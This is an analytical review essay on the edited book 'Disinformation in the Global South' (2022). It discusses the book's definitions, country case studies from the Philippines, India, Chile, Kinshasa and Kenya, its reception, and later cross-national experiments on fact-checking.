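# Disinformation in the Global South (2022), edited by Herman Wasserman and Dani Madrid-Morales

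## What does the book argue, and on what grounds?

*Disinformation in the Global South* (2022) is an academic collection about false information in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Arab world. Wiley Blackwell published it, and the e-book is dated 1 April 2022 and has 272 pages. Both editors, Herman Wasserman and Dani Madrid-Morales, were journalists before they became academics. Wasserman was professor of media studies at the University of Cape Town when the book appeared. He now chairs the journalism department at Stellenbosch University and directs its Centre for Information Integrity in Africa, according to the Social Science Research Council's profile *Herman Wasserman*. Information integrity, now a common term in international bodies, means that people can find and trust accurate information. Madrid-Morales was an assistant professor at the University of Houston and moved to Sheffield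 in April 2022, according to the University of Sheffield's *Dr Dani Madrid-Morales*. The university has since announced that he will be a co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Communication* for four years from September 2026.

The thirteen chapters fall into three parts.

| Part | Chapter and authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Histories, Theories, and Methods | 1. Tandoc | Fake news in the Philippines |
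| | 2. Bebawi | Arab journalism |
| | 3. Kumar | Disputes over history in India |
| | 4. Madrid-Morales and Wasserman | Comparative research methods |
| Cultures of Disinformation | 5. Pype and Maluta Makaya | Kinshasa |
| | 6. Bachmann, Grassau and Labarca | Chile's 2019 protests |
| | 7. Kuru and colleagues | WhatsApp in three countries |
| | 8. Fang | "Rumor debunking" in China |
| | 9. Lanuza and Arguelles | Southeast Asian media systems |
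| | 10. Lugo-Ocando and Martinisi | Statistics as a remedy |
| Responses: Southern Perspectives | 11. Schiffrin and Cunliffe-Jones | Policy |
| | 12. Tully | Kenya |
| | 13. Shabbir, Posetti and Simon | Three news organisations |

The contents list shows no editors' introduction, so the book's general argument is spread across the editors' chapter 4, their short conclusion, and a long foreword by Guy Berger, who was then a director at UNESCO.

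### The terms, and the trouble with intent

Misinformation is false information that people pass on without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is made or spread on purpose to deceive. Fake news is a falsehood in the form of a news report, though politicians also use the phrase to discredit journalists. Edson Tandoc, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, discusses these terms in the opening chapter and warns that intent is hard to study. Disinformation works partly because its makers hide what they want, and the people who share it may have different aims from those who made it. In Tandoc's example, one person invents a message to discredit a rival business and another forwards it to warn loved ones.

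Berger finds a further difficulty in the usual scheme, which Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan set out in 2017. It defines disinformation as content that senders know is false and share to cause harm, and misinformation as false content that they believe and share without meaning harm. Neither definition covers people who forward a story they know is false just for fun, or an activist who smears an opponent with a rumour that the activist believes. Berger also asks how to classify a ranking algorithm that engineers designed to hold attention and that promotes false posts as a side effect.

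The choice of label affects the choice of remedy. If the problem is called misinformation, the answer seems to be education, chiefly in media literacy, the skills of judging, checking and using media content. If it is called disinformation, governments and companies turn to blocking, account removal or criminal law, which Berger fears could threaten legitimate speech. But a false cure for COVID-19 can do the same damage whatever the sender intended, so he uses "disinformation" for any false or misleading content that could harm human rights. Other contributors use narrower definitions. Wasserman's later projects use "information disorder" as an umbrella term for misinformation, disinformation and other harmful content. The term appears in the title of LIRNEasia's *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South* (2026), a study with Wasserman on its research team.

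Audrey Hatfield explains in her review of the book that the editors use "Global South" to refer to countries on the economic, political and cultural margins, rather than as a strictly geographical term. She adds that the term acknowledges the history of colonialism that put many of them there. The Global North is the remaining, wealthy countries, chiefly in North America and Europe. The Global South therefore includes Singapore, China and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which differ enormously in wealth and in the reach of the state. Such a broad category supports the claim that conditions outside the North are different much better than it supports any claim that Southern countries resemble one another.

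### Three claims in one

The book makes three separate claims, which its editors and admirers tend to present together. The first is that most studies of disinformation concern Northern countries. The second is that theories, methods and remedies from the North miss the causes of falsehood elsewhere. The third is that Southern societies faced organised falsehood well before the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016 made it a fashionable subject. Madrid-Morales combined the first and third when he told the University of Sheffield that the book looks at countries "that are often overlooked" although they have dealt with the problem for a very long time.

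The simplest claim is about coverage. Berger writes that much scholarship, prompted by disputed votes and the pandemic, has dealt with the United States and Britain, and has focused on Facebook and Twitter more than on other channels. Martin Emmer (2023), a communication scholar in Berlin, concludes in his review that what passes for the global state of research describes a small part of the world's population. More studies in more places would close this gap, even if they used Northern theories unchanged.

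With transfer the stakes rise, because if this claim is right, more research of the same Northern-centric kind (Northern in its cases and concepts, but presented as general) would only spread the error. Tandoc sorts existing explanations of why people fall for falsehoods into those about individual thinking, such as confirmation bias, those about platforms and those about the messages themselves. He then adds structural conditions, from internet access to cultural norms. Berger's foreword contains several mechanisms of this structural sort:

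- **Cost.** Where users struggle from one expensive data purchase to the next, many cannot afford to share falsehoods heavily or to join online mobs.
- **Captured media.** Where the government or its allies control the main outlets, those outlets, and free-to-air broadcasters above all, may spread more falsehood than social media do. They often do it by leaving things out, and audiences come to expect it.
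- **Diffuse distrust.** Northern researchers worry about echo chambers, in which people trust their own side's sources too much. Elsewhere people may regard every outlet as somebody's mouthpiece and look for the truth somewhere in the mix. Churches may then carry more weight than newspapers.

If Berger is right about distrust, a campaign to restore faith in established media would fail in such a country, because the public has good reason for its doubts. But he hedges these points and cites no survey for them, so the evidence has to come from the country chapters. Noah Zweig (2023), another reviewer, finds a common theme in those chapters, which is that disinformation thrives in the South mainly because of problems older than the internet, many of them left over from colonial rule.

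*Critical disinformation studies* (2021), an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, makes much the same demand as the book for attention to history, culture and power, but in research on the United States, where race plays a key part in what disinformation producers say and in who responds to it. If American research also suffers from neglect of American history, the problem may be theory that ignores context, wherever it comes from. The claim that theory fails to transfer would then be broader, and less specific to the Global South, than the book's framing suggests.

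Berger lists precedents to argue that disinformation was a problem outside the West first. Ukraine was a target of foreign information operations long before Americans became aware of interference in 2016. In the Philippines, local operators with backing at the highest levels organised trolling against independent journalists before this happened in the United States. Facebook neglected harmful content in the Philippines, and hatred against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, before internet companies were slow to act on the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, refined its methods in many other countries as well as in the Brexit and Trump campaigns.

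These examples establish less than they seem to, because Ukraine does not usually count as part of the Global South and all of them belong to the internet age. Berger's contrast is therefore between the Anglo-American cases and everywhere else. The examples show that particular digital techniques had early victims outside the United States and Britain, which differs from the older history that other contributors trace to dictatorship and colonial rule. That older history is not unique to the South either, as Tandoc himself writes that falsehoods "have always plagued social life". The examples do support the criticism that researchers and companies could have seen some of the trouble coming but did not look.

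If the causes of disinformation are so local that Northern theory fails in Manila, it is not obvious why lessons from Manila should hold in Ohio. Yet the publisher says that Southern experience will be highly instructive for readers around the world. Berger describes the problem as a mixture of generic elements and highly varied local ones. This is sensible, but which elements are generic and which are local is an empirical question that only comparison can settle.

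### Chapter 4: comparison without imported concepts

The editors, Madrid-Morales and Wasserman, address comparison directly in their own chapter. Zweig reports that they place the study of misinformation within the longer history of research on how mass communication affects audiences. Louis Davison (2022), in *Addressing Disinformation In The Global South*, quotes their judgement that disinformation studies are becoming "akin to a field of their own", with distinct theories and methods drawn from several disciplines. He also reports their complaint that the South lacks comparative studies.

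In Emmer's account, they want larger research designs and more thorough data collection. They also warn researchers not to simply carry over Western theories and methods that fail to capture how Southern societies work. Zweig describes this warning as a call for a less media-centred approach that starts from each country's politics, society and economy.

Each demand is reasonable, but they are hard to meet together. A large comparison needs a common measure. Researchers who want to know whether people encounter more fake news in Kenya than in Germany must ask the same question in both countries, and the answers are comparable only if "fake news" means the same thing to both publics. Berger notes that ordinary people apply the idea of falsehood to a wide and contradictory range of content. Counting false posts would avoid the survey problem but miss a state broadcaster that misleads by omission.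 Researchers could instead develop the concepts anew in each country, as anthropologists do. They would then understand each country better but could no longer rank or correlate them.

Other chapters show how contributors deal with this in practice. Pype and Maluta Makaya stay close to the vocabulary of one city, Kinshasa. Kuru and colleagues compare WhatsApp users in Singapore, Turkey and the United States. Lanuza and Arguelles take a framework that Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini devised for Western media systems and apply it to eleven Southeast Asian countries. The editors are suspicious of this kind of import, but Lanuza and Arguelles borrow openly and treat the framework's fit as part of the question. The editors' warning is therefore best read narrowly, as one against untested transfer. Researchers can do fieldwork first to shape their questions, then use pilot studies to check that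 the questions work the same way across countries before comparing the answers.

Such work costs money and needs data that platforms rarely release. Berger says that secrecy hampers research everywhere and that more openness would particularly help scholars outside the United States and Britain. Hatfield reports that the editors conclude by calling for further research in the South. That call responds to the coverage claim, but it is harder to settle who will set the concepts for the new studies, which depends a good deal on who funds them.

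### Chapter 10: are facts a Northern remedy?

Jairo Lugo-Ocando and Alessandro Martinisi push the transfer claim as far as it will go. Their chapter's subtitle announces that statistics and data "can no longer confront disinformation in the Global South". Their target is positivism, the doctrine that genuine knowledge rests on observation and measurement and that facts hold whatever the observer's culture or values. A positivist meets a false rumour about crime by publishing the crime figures. From the three reviewers' accounts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

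1. The practice of answering myth with number goes back to the European Enlightenment (Emmer), and Northern journalism grew up with it, treating statistics as beyond dispute (Zweig).
2. Colonial powers used the same numbers as instruments of rule (Zweig), often with the complicity of journalists (Davison).
3. Journalists still rely on opaque statistics that they cannot examine or contest, which lets those in power bend the figures to their own ends (Davison).
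4. The authority of positivism has meanwhile waned, and leaders such as Vladimir Putin exploit manipulated statistics (Zweig).
5. Correction by cold numbers therefore reaches its limits when it meets the cultures of the Global South (Emmer).

The argument is weakest between the fourth step and the fifth. Steps two to four concern power, meaning who collects the figures, who can check them and who profits, while step five concerns knowledge itself. Calling a statistic manipulated assumes that a more accurate one exists or could exist, and a positivist would agree. The New Republic's *Why Dictators Love Development Statistics* shows that the complaint about power can be taken a long way without objecting to numbers themselves. From Ethiopia to Kazakhstan, the data that flatter an authoritarian regime often come from that regime, and outsiders can hardly verify anything inside a closed society.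 This is equally a reason to distrust those figures and to want better ones.

Price and Gargiulo, who wrote *Lies, Damned Lies, and "Official" Statistics* (2021), belong to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which makes independent statistical estimates. The group's work spans five continents, and truth commissions and international criminal tribunals have used it. But a figure that persuades a judge may not persuade a WhatsApp group. In *Democracy's data paradox*, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data urges governments to strengthen public data and teach media literacy so that citizens can resist falsehood. This advice suits a state with weak statistics and honest intentions, but it offers little where the lies come from the statistical office itself.

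The problem also exists in the North. Saubestre and Trivedi (2025), in *When U.S. Data Lies, the World Listens*, accuse the Trump administration of "data theater", meaning the manipulation of statistics and suppression of data behind procedures that look legitimate. If they are right, citizens of the richest Northern country now face a problem that Lugo-Ocando and Martinisi associate with the South. The example supports the latter's account of power but weakens their account of culture. The cultural account was already difficult to defend, because the idea that Southern publics are culturally less open to evidence comes uncomfortably close to an old colonial prejudice.

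Berger defends a milder position with fewer drawbacks. He argues that people take in facts as parts of stories tied to ideologies and identities, so an accurate correction can fail to change anyone's mind. He thinks this holds in the West too. He considers fact-checking necessary but generally insufficient, and he worries about what happens when people must judge truth alone, with no expert sources they trust. The other contributors mostly agree with him. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, co-author of the next chapter, founded Africa's first fact-checking organisation in 2012, and he and Anya Schiffrin still treat fact-checking as one of the main responses, provided that people with local knowledge design it.

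## What do the case studies show about how falsehoods spread and how people respond?

Eight of the thirteen chapters study particular countries or groups of users, and they provide much of the evidence for the claim that falsehoods outside the Global North have their own causes. Several are interpretive essays, one draws on long fieldwork in a single city, and one reports a survey in three countries. These methods support different kinds of conclusions, and only the survey supports numerical estimates.

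### Paid production and cheap access in the Philippines

Tandoc describes political falsehood in the Philippines as a trade with clients, contractors and piece rates. He relies on earlier research, notably by Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes, whose report *Architects of Networked Disinformation* looks at how people produce the material. In Tandoc's summary, a campaign runs as follows:

1. A client, usually a politician, hires a legitimate public relations firm or practitioner.
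2. The firm brings in social media operators, who manage networks of influencers and paid trolls.
3. The influencers and trolls post messages and comments that look spontaneous.
4. Real users see the activity and respond, which spreads the message further at no cost to the client.

The fourth step turns disinformation into misinformation, because many of the people who pass the message on believe it. Tandoc also spoke to a freelancer who does this work and also writes fake product reviews. Such freelancers follow talking points and earn a fee for each project, plus a bonus when a fake comment attracts many likes or replies. Trolls sometimes forget to delete their instructions, so the published comment includes the order to copy and paste it.

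Operators need accounts that look real, so they rent dormant ones from their owners. Tandoc suspects a rented account whenever an abusive comment comes from a profile with a Bible verse on it. Operators also buy audiences. A Facebook page may begin as a fan page for a Korean boy band, gather thousands of followers and start promoting a politician months later. The content can be crude. When critics attacked a project to cover part of the Manila Bay shore with crushed dolomite, a viral post responded with a photograph of a beautiful white beach that was actually in France.

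The state takes part as well. In September 2020 Facebook removed 57 accounts, 31 pages and 20 Instagram accounts that originated in the Philippines and were traced to the military and police. Some of the accounts had accused government critics of being communists. The president responded by threatening to ban Facebook.

This evidence explains how the trade works, but not how many votes it changes. Tandoc had little direct contact with the trade, and Facebook's figures count only the accounts it found and removed.

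In his chapter's subtitle, he asks whether falsehoods can spread fast when the internet is slow. Price is part of the answer, as Emmer reports that a free version of Facebook cemented the importance of social media in Filipino life. National Geographic's *In this country, social media is successfully rewriting an autocratic past* describes a related programme, Free Basics, which let anyone in the country with a smartphone reach basic internet services. Where Facebook is free and the rest of the web is not, people can read a false post for nothing but must pay to check it elsewhere. The Philippine case shows how expensive data, which Berger's foreword suggested slows falsehoods down, can help them spread when one platform is free.

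Tandoc's other explanation is cultural. According to Hatfield, Tandoc argues that collectivist societies value harmony, family ties and seniority, so people may hesitate to contradict an older relative who forwards a story, even when they know it is false. The idea remains popular, and Information Matters' *Facebook Is the Internet* (2026) still describes Filipino opinion as something that communities form together, with influencers acting as reporters. But Tandoc rightly offers his contextual factors only "for scholarly scrutiny". To test the effect of free access, researchers would have to compare people who have it with similar people who pay. Testing deference would require comparing how people treat the same false message from an uncle and from a younger cousin.

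### History and distrust

The chapters on India, Chile and the Arab world trace disinformation back to earlier colonial or authoritarian regimes that controlled what people could know. The public learned to distrust official accounts, and that distrust later made it easier for falsehoods to spread.

Sangeet Kumar writes about amateur historians in India who, Zweig reports, use online images, videos and texts to dispute facts about the country's past. They want a version of history that makes the present easier to accept. According to Davison, Kumar traces their audience's scepticism towards official history to the colonial experience and sees WhatsApp as the channel that spreads their versions within private circles.

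A false claim may spread with little to support it. Manimugdha Sharma's Times of India article *Faking history starts online* (2017) describes a photograph that circulated on Twitter and Facebook as "the real Tipu Sultan", with furious comments from the Hindu right. Tipu Sultan was a Muslim ruler of Mysore who died in 1799, before photography existed. The man in the picture was Tippu Tip, a slave trader from Zanzibar.

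Kumar's kind of analysis can show which stories circulate and why they might appeal, but not how many people believe them or whether memories of colonial rule do more to spread them than present-day party politics. Party politics deserves weight as an explanation because politicians in office also rewrite the past. Aanchal (2025) reports in *The Battle for the Past* that a deputy chief minister of Rajasthan, from India's ruling party, named a new inscription at the memorial in Haldighati, where a Hindu ruler fought the Mughal army in 1576, as her greatest achievement in the post. Another difficulty is that colonial histories were often biased, so disputing them is frequently good scholarship. Distrust of official history can lead to either revision or fabrication, and a researcher has to separate the two case by case.

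*Aliens, spies, and staged vandalism* (Bachmann, Grassau and Labarca, 2022) examines the political, social and media conditions in which Chileans encountered a mixture of disinformation and true news that was hard to believe during the crisis that began in October 2019. On 9 October, President Sebastián Piñera, a conservative millionaire who had once owned a television network, called the country a "true oasis with a stable democracy". Less than ten days later, there were looting, violent clashes with police and soldiers, and human rights violations.

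A person who rejects every implausible claim will also reject some true ones. Officials added to the confusion. *U.S. Says Russian Trolls Stoking Conflict in Chile* (Brunnstrom and Sherwood, 2019) quotes a senior State Department official who saw "clear indications" that people were using social media to skew the unrest. Two months later, Dazed's *The influence of K-Pop is being linked to the Chilean riots* covered a real "big data analysis" of the protests that pointed to Korean pop music as a foreign influence.

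According to Zweig, Bachmann and her co-authors trace the problem to Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, which left Chileans with an enormous distrust of the media. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove from one country. Pinochet left office in 1990, and the abstract mentions a more recent reason for suspicion, a president who used to own a television network. If the dictatorship is the main cause, Chileans who lived through it should trust the media less than younger ones do, unless parents passed their distrust on. Evidence of such a gap would make the historical argument much stronger.

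Chileans still looked for verification despite distrust of established media. IJNet's *The fact-checking ecosystem that prepared Chile for the COVID-19 infodemic* reports that Fast Check CL, one of several projects to come out of the protests, had more than 180,000 Instagram followers just over a year later. Bachmann told IJNet that more people were consulting such projects. The follower count is evidence of demand for fact-checking, but it doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

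Saba Bebawi's essay *Disinformation in Arab Media* (2022) makes the broadest of the historical arguments. It calls disinformation "the norm" in Arab countries in general and attributes it mainly to the oral nature of Arab societies and to "emotive and secretive elements" in their cultures, with a briefer discussion of politics. As Hatfield summarises the argument about language, Arabic has many literary expressions built on exaggeration and repetition, and Arab journalism grew out of that tradition, so it often persuades through emotion. Davison gives more prominence to the state and writes that government-run media drove people to get their information from the street and from private circles.

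The cultural half of this argument generalises too much. Arab countries differ widely in wealth, politics and press freedom, and a trait they all share cannot explain why some have worse news media than others. Emotional reporting can also be accurate, and officials can lie in dry statements. Bebawi's own remedy counts against the cultural explanation too, because she looks to the region's new investigative journalists, who work from evidence and come from the same culture.

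Political explanations are more convincing here. In IEMed's *Mediterranean Yearbook 2019*, Aziz Douai argues that authoritarian rule and political upheaval drive much of the disinformation in Arab media. *Decoding the Echo Chamber*, an introduction to a journal issue on fake news in the region, identifies some governments and influential businesses as the usual organisers of campaigns that began before social media. On this view, secrecy may be less a feature of Arab culture than a sensible habit under governments that punish people for speaking. One could test the two explanations by comparing Arabic-language outlets under different degrees of state control. If language and style were the main cause, the outlets would be similarly misleading.

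### Everyday life: Kinshasa and WhatsApp

Katrien Pype and Sébastien Maluta Makaya start from how people in Kinshasa talk about lying. Both have done research in the city since 2003, and their chapter is ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods among people to learn what a practice means to them. The approach works from small details. Another of Pype's papers, *On digital avoidance* (2022), begins with a 20-second clip of a band's spokesman asleep in a noisy bar, which several celebrity pages had posted.

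Their most striking evidence is the vocabulary of residents, who speak of "mendelism" and of politicians who "mendel". In this vocabulary, members of parliament are apprentices who learn and practise mendelism in parliament. The two researchers say, in a passage Davison quotes, that many residents see politics as simply "a concerted effort to shamelessly lie". Emmer adds that residents have developed many individual strategies for coping with unreliable information.

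This finding fits poorly with the usual definitions, which assume that a lie works by deceiving someone. If listeners expect a politician to lie, a lie may deceive few of them but can still do damage, because they will also discount the politician's true statements. The word "mendelism" shows only that people find political lying worth naming, not how often politicians lie or whether residents detect lies better than other people do. Two researchers in one city cannot settle those questions, and people in the Congolese countryside may have different habits from people in Kinshasa.

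Ozan Kuru and four colleagues put the same questions to WhatsApp users in Singapore, Turkey and the United States. Their chapter, as summarised in NUS's *Encountering and Correcting Misinformation on WhatsApp* (2023), finds that people who trust the members of their group see less risk of misinformation there but, in all three countries, are more likely to correct it. People who use WhatsApp for news are more aware of the risk, yet in Turkey and Singapore they are no more likely to correct others. Older people in Turkey and the United States say they correct others less often.

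A companion article by the same team, *Reconsidering Misinformation in WhatsApp Groups* (Kuru, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), gives the details, using an August 2019 survey of 1,272 people in the United States, 1,193 in Singapore and 1,199 in Turkey. Respondents described the WhatsApp group they used most, or the most important one if there were several. The researchers used the 3,101 usable responses to fit a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once. Each figure below is the change in the second quantity that goes with a one-unit rise in the first.

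| Relationship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Group consists of family or close friends → trust in members | +0.33 |
| Trust in members → perceived risk of misinformation | −0.24 |
| Trust in members → correcting others | +0.26 |
| Amount of information received → perceived risk | +0.31 |
| Amount of information received → correcting others | +0.10 |
| Perceived risk → correcting others | +0.12 |

Trust is directly associated with more correction, but it also lowers people's sense of risk, and people who sense less risk correct less. This indirect effect is about −0.03 (−0.24 × 0.12), so on these estimates the net association between trust and correction is still positive, at about +0.23.

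Kuru and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Everyone answered at a single point in time, so the model cannot show that trust causes correction. Respondents came from online panels that were not random samples, and both outcomes are self-reported. Low perceived risk may mean that members are complacent or that the group contains few falsehoods.

Correcting people does not always persuade them. In *No “Me” in Misinformation*, a five-day experiment with 114 students in Singapore, members of a chat group found a correction more credible when it came from someone they knew. But *Community‐Driven Fact‐Checking on WhatsApp* finds that users often ignore corrections or take offence at them.

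### Responses: Kenyan audiences and three newsrooms

Tully (2022), in *Responses to Misinformation*, used focus groups and interviews to ask Kenyans how they judge what they see online and who should stop misinformation. According to Emmer, they saw themselves as experienced in dealing with misinformation and responsible for doing so. Zweig reports that many know they are being lied to and respond with humour. Davison writes that Kenyans have long used satire to undermine the stories told by the powerful, and that people often share misinformation "just for fun", a motive that Berger said the standard definitions leave out.

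Focus groups can reveal such motives but are poor at measuring skill, because people who say in front of others that they can spot a lie may be right or may be protecting their pride. Mudavadi and Zhang (2026), in *Others Are More Impacted by “Fake News”!*, surveyed 883 Kenyans online and found that respondents thought fake news affected other people more than themselves. Unless the sample was unusually discerning, some of them were overconfident. Those who saw a bigger gap between themselves and others were also more likely to support censorship. According to Reuters Institute data cited in The Standard's *How Kenya's election misinformation spreads faster than facts*, at least 75 per cent of Kenyan news consumers struggle to tell real news from fake online, which hardly fits the picture of a public practised at spotting falsehoods.

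People may also not use the skills they have. In later interviews for *Exploring Kenyans' interactions with misinformation on WhatsApp*, Mudavadi and Tully found that people knew the dangers but hesitated to correct family and friends, partly for fear of embarrassment. Tandoc attributes a similar reluctance to Asian values. Since it also appears in Kenya, deference to elders may be a local form of a more general wish to avoid awkwardness. The Kenyan finding also seems to contradict Kuru's finding that trust encourages correction. The two are compatible if trust and rank are separate, since a man can trust his aunt completely and still not dare to tell her she is wrong. Kuru's questions covered trust, acceptance and care within the group, but not seniority.

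Shabbir, Posetti and Simon (2022), in *How three mission-driven news organizations in the Global South combat disinformation*, turn from audiences to journalists. Their chapter draws on research at Oxford's Reuters Institute between 2017 and 2019. According to Reuters Institute's *How innovation and storytelling are helping fight against disinformation*, Julie Posetti spent a month inside the newsrooms, and the study also rests on more than 40 long interviews with their staff. All three outlets began online:

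- **Rappler**, which Maria Ressa founded in the Philippines in 2011, mapped and exposed coordinated networks of accounts. It also investigated the government's drug war and campaigned for press freedom.
- **Daily Maverick**, founded in South Africa in 2009, relied on investigative reporting. The Quint's *Reuters Institute Study on How International News Organisations Combat Disinformation* credits it with exposing the disinformation scandal around Bell Pottinger, a London public relations firm.
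- **The Quint**, in India, built up a fact-checking section, WebQoof, and worked with its audience to find and debunk false claims.

The newsrooms combined network analysis, fact-checking with audiences and traditional investigation when covering elections, according to the Reuters Institute. Emmer says the chapter presents this networked approach, with help from civil society, as a powerful answer to disinformation.

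The evidence for "powerful" is thin. The researchers chose newsrooms that were already committed to fighting disinformation, did not compare them with ordinary ones, and relied mainly on people describing their own work. The benefits the Reuters Institute reports are closer ties with audiences and, in some cases, new revenue. These are valuable to a struggling newsroom, but they do not show that fewer people believed falsehoods. The study is more convincing on what journalists can uncover. Rappler and Daily Maverick identified the people behind campaigns, which correcting one post at a time cannot do.

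### What the cases share and where they differ

Powerful people are a source of falsehoods in nearly every country studied. Politicians in the Philippines pay for them, and the security forces there have produced their own. Residents of Kinshasa expect falsehoods from parliament, and governments in the Arab world shape the news. A literacy campaign that treats careless users as the main problem would miss much of the falsehood that comes from powerful people.

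Distrust is also common, but people distrust different things. Chileans distrust the media after a dictatorship, while the Indians in Kumar's case study distrust official history. In Kenya, Tully (2022) reports in a companion article, *Everyday News Use and Misinformation in Kenya*, that most focus group participants considered mainstream news the most trustworthy kind. Berger describes a public that regards every outlet as somebody's mouthpiece, which may be true of Kinshasa but is not true of these Kenyan participants.

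People's motives for spreading falsehoods also differ. A Filipino freelancer writes for a fee, an amateur historian in India writes for a cause, and a Kenyan may forward a false story because it is funny. Exposing the freelancer's client might hurt the freelancer's business, but it would not stop people from forwarding stories that amuse them.

The difference in the chapters' methods matters most for the book's larger argument. The chapters that make the strongest case for local causes each study one country or region, so they cannot show that the same causes are absent in the North. Kuru and colleagues, whose chapter does include a Northern country, found much the same pattern in all three countries they studied. They call their results "overwhelmingly consistent", with only small differences, mainly by age and sex. But they studied how people behave in small groups, not who pays for falsehoods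 or why people distrust their newspapers. Friends in a chat may well behave similarly in Istanbul and Ohio even if the lies they receive come from different sources. Those sources are not always local, since Bell Pottinger, a firm at the centre of a South African scandal, was based in London.

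## How was the book received, and does later evidence support its argument?

Reviewers liked the book. Zweig calls it excellent and the first collection of its kind, and values its practical proposals, such as coordinated media literacy campaigns. Davison finds it "captivating and complete" and sees it as a step towards making communication research less Western. Emmer expects it to guide further work, including general theories of disinformation. Hatfield, then a master's student at Columbia University, where the contributor Anya Schiffrin works, praises its attention to context. She adds that the same approach may suit the Global North.

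All four reviews are short and mostly go through the chapters in turn. None of the reviewers checks the book's claims against outside data, so their praise doesn't show that its argument is correct. Zweig makes the only pointed criticism, that the contributors, except those of chapter 10, pay too little attention to Russia. Wasserman and two colleagues later cite the book in the opening chapter of the 2026 volume from LIRNEasia and its partners, where they call for more research rooted in the South. Because Wasserman is citing a book he edited, the citation is little evidence of its influence on anyone else.

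### Gaps in the book's own coverage

The book covers Asia far better than Latin America or Africa. Chile is the only Latin American country with its own chapter, so Brazil and Mexico have none. Two chapters each deal with a single African country, and one of those is really about one city, Kinshasa. South Africa shares a chapter with India and the Philippines.

Seven of the thirteen chapters, including those on Kinshasa and Kenya, have a first author at a university in the United States, Britain or Australia. This count uses the affiliations Davison lists and places Madrid-Morales at Houston. Affiliation is a crude measure, since Pype and Maluta Makaya had worked in Kinshasa for almost two decades. Still, the book follows a wider pattern. *Where is the “Global South” located in scientific research?* (2025), an analysis of about 17,000 articles published between 1994 and 2024, finds that most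 authors and funding come from Northern institutions, particularly American ones, although contributions from South Africa, India, China and Brazil are growing.

### The coverage claim

Later evidence supports the book's complaint that most research concerns the Global North. For USAID's *What factors and dynamics foster*, the political scientist Robert Blair and five colleagues gathered evidence on 176 interventions from 155 studies. According to recent reviews, including theirs, more than 80 per cent of misinformation research is conducted in the Global North.

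Counts in narrower fields show a similar imbalance. *Living Evidence Synthesis 22.1* covers attempts to counter health misinformation. Of its 49 studies that took place in a single country or territory, 25 took place in the United States. Four, or about 8 per cent, took place in sub-Saharan Africa, one each in Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Zimbabwe. Mongabay India's *Climate misinformation leads people to lose hope and faith in science* (2025) reports that a review of 300 studies on climate information also found a severe gap in the South.

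A simple split between North and South, however, hides differences within the South. *Mapping the terrain of social media misinformation* (2025) names the United States and China as the largest contributors to the research, and the book counts China as part of the South. More Chinese papers would raise the South's share without adding to what is known about Congo. Research within a region can also be uneven. According to *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), much South Asian work focuses on one platform, such as WhatsApp, or one issue, such as COVID-19.

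### Corrections in many countries

Several large experiments suggest that some findings from the Global North hold up rather well in the Global South. A shortage of studies in the South does not prove that Northern findings fail there.

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and found surprisingly little variation between countries. Fact-checkers had a stake in the result because Britain's Full Fact helped to start the study with Africa Check and Argentina's Chequeado, though they decided to write up the findings whatever the outcome (Full Fact, *Fact checking works*, 2021).

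In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) tested corrections on 10,600 people, including samples in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Each participant completed three trials, each on a different false claim. In each trial, participants were randomly assigned to see nothing, the false claim alone, or the false claim followed by a correction.

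The largest experiment concerns sharing. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023) recruited 34,286 social media users and showed each ten true and ten false headlines about the pandemic. The headlines came from one pool of 45, so Nigerians and Britons judged the same material. One group rated the headlines for accuracy, and another said which they would share. A third group first rated the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, as a reminder to think about truth, and a fourth read four short tips on digital literacy. The researchers then measured "sharing discernment", the willingness to share true headlines minus the willingness to share false ones.

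| Remedy | Average effect | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks, 4 countries | False belief down by at least 0.59 on a 5-point scale | Most effects still detectable |
| Fact-checks, 10 countries | Accuracy up by 0.16 on a 4-point scale | 39% of the gain left (p = 0.06) |
| Accuracy prompt, 16 countries | Sharing discernment up by 0.171 | Measured immediately only |
| Literacy tips, 16 countries | Sharing discernment up by 0.076 | Measured immediately only |

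The fact-checking results are strong evidence against Lugo-Ocando and Martinisi's pessimism about data. Argentines, Nigerians and South Africans formed more accurate beliefs after reading a correction, much as the British did. In the ten-country trial, the researchers took the corrections of two claims from PolitiFact, an American organisation, and only had them translated. The effects of these corrections did not differ reliably from those of corrections of claims specific to each country, except in one comparison involving a claim about the Gates Foundation. Corrections also had a larger effect than the falsehoods, which lowered accuracy by 0.09. A more recent experiment with Chinese university students, *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?*, found that fact-checking failed with some of them but did not strengthen the false belief.

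Porter and colleagues found that corrections changed beliefs, but found no evidence that they made people more willing to be vaccinated. Their trial could have missed a modest effect on willingness. The effect on beliefs that remained after two weeks, 39 per cent of the original, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The team could not recontact people in Nigeria, Peru or South Africa, so this figure includes no African country.

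The sixteen-country experiment provides the best evidence against the transfer claim, but also some of the best evidence for it. In every country, people who thought more analytically were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Averaging the ratings of just 15 ordinary people distinguished true headlines from false ones more than 90 per cent of the time in almost all countries. Andrew Guess, commenting for Schoenberger, considered the results conclusive evidence that the psychology of misinformation is similar around the world.

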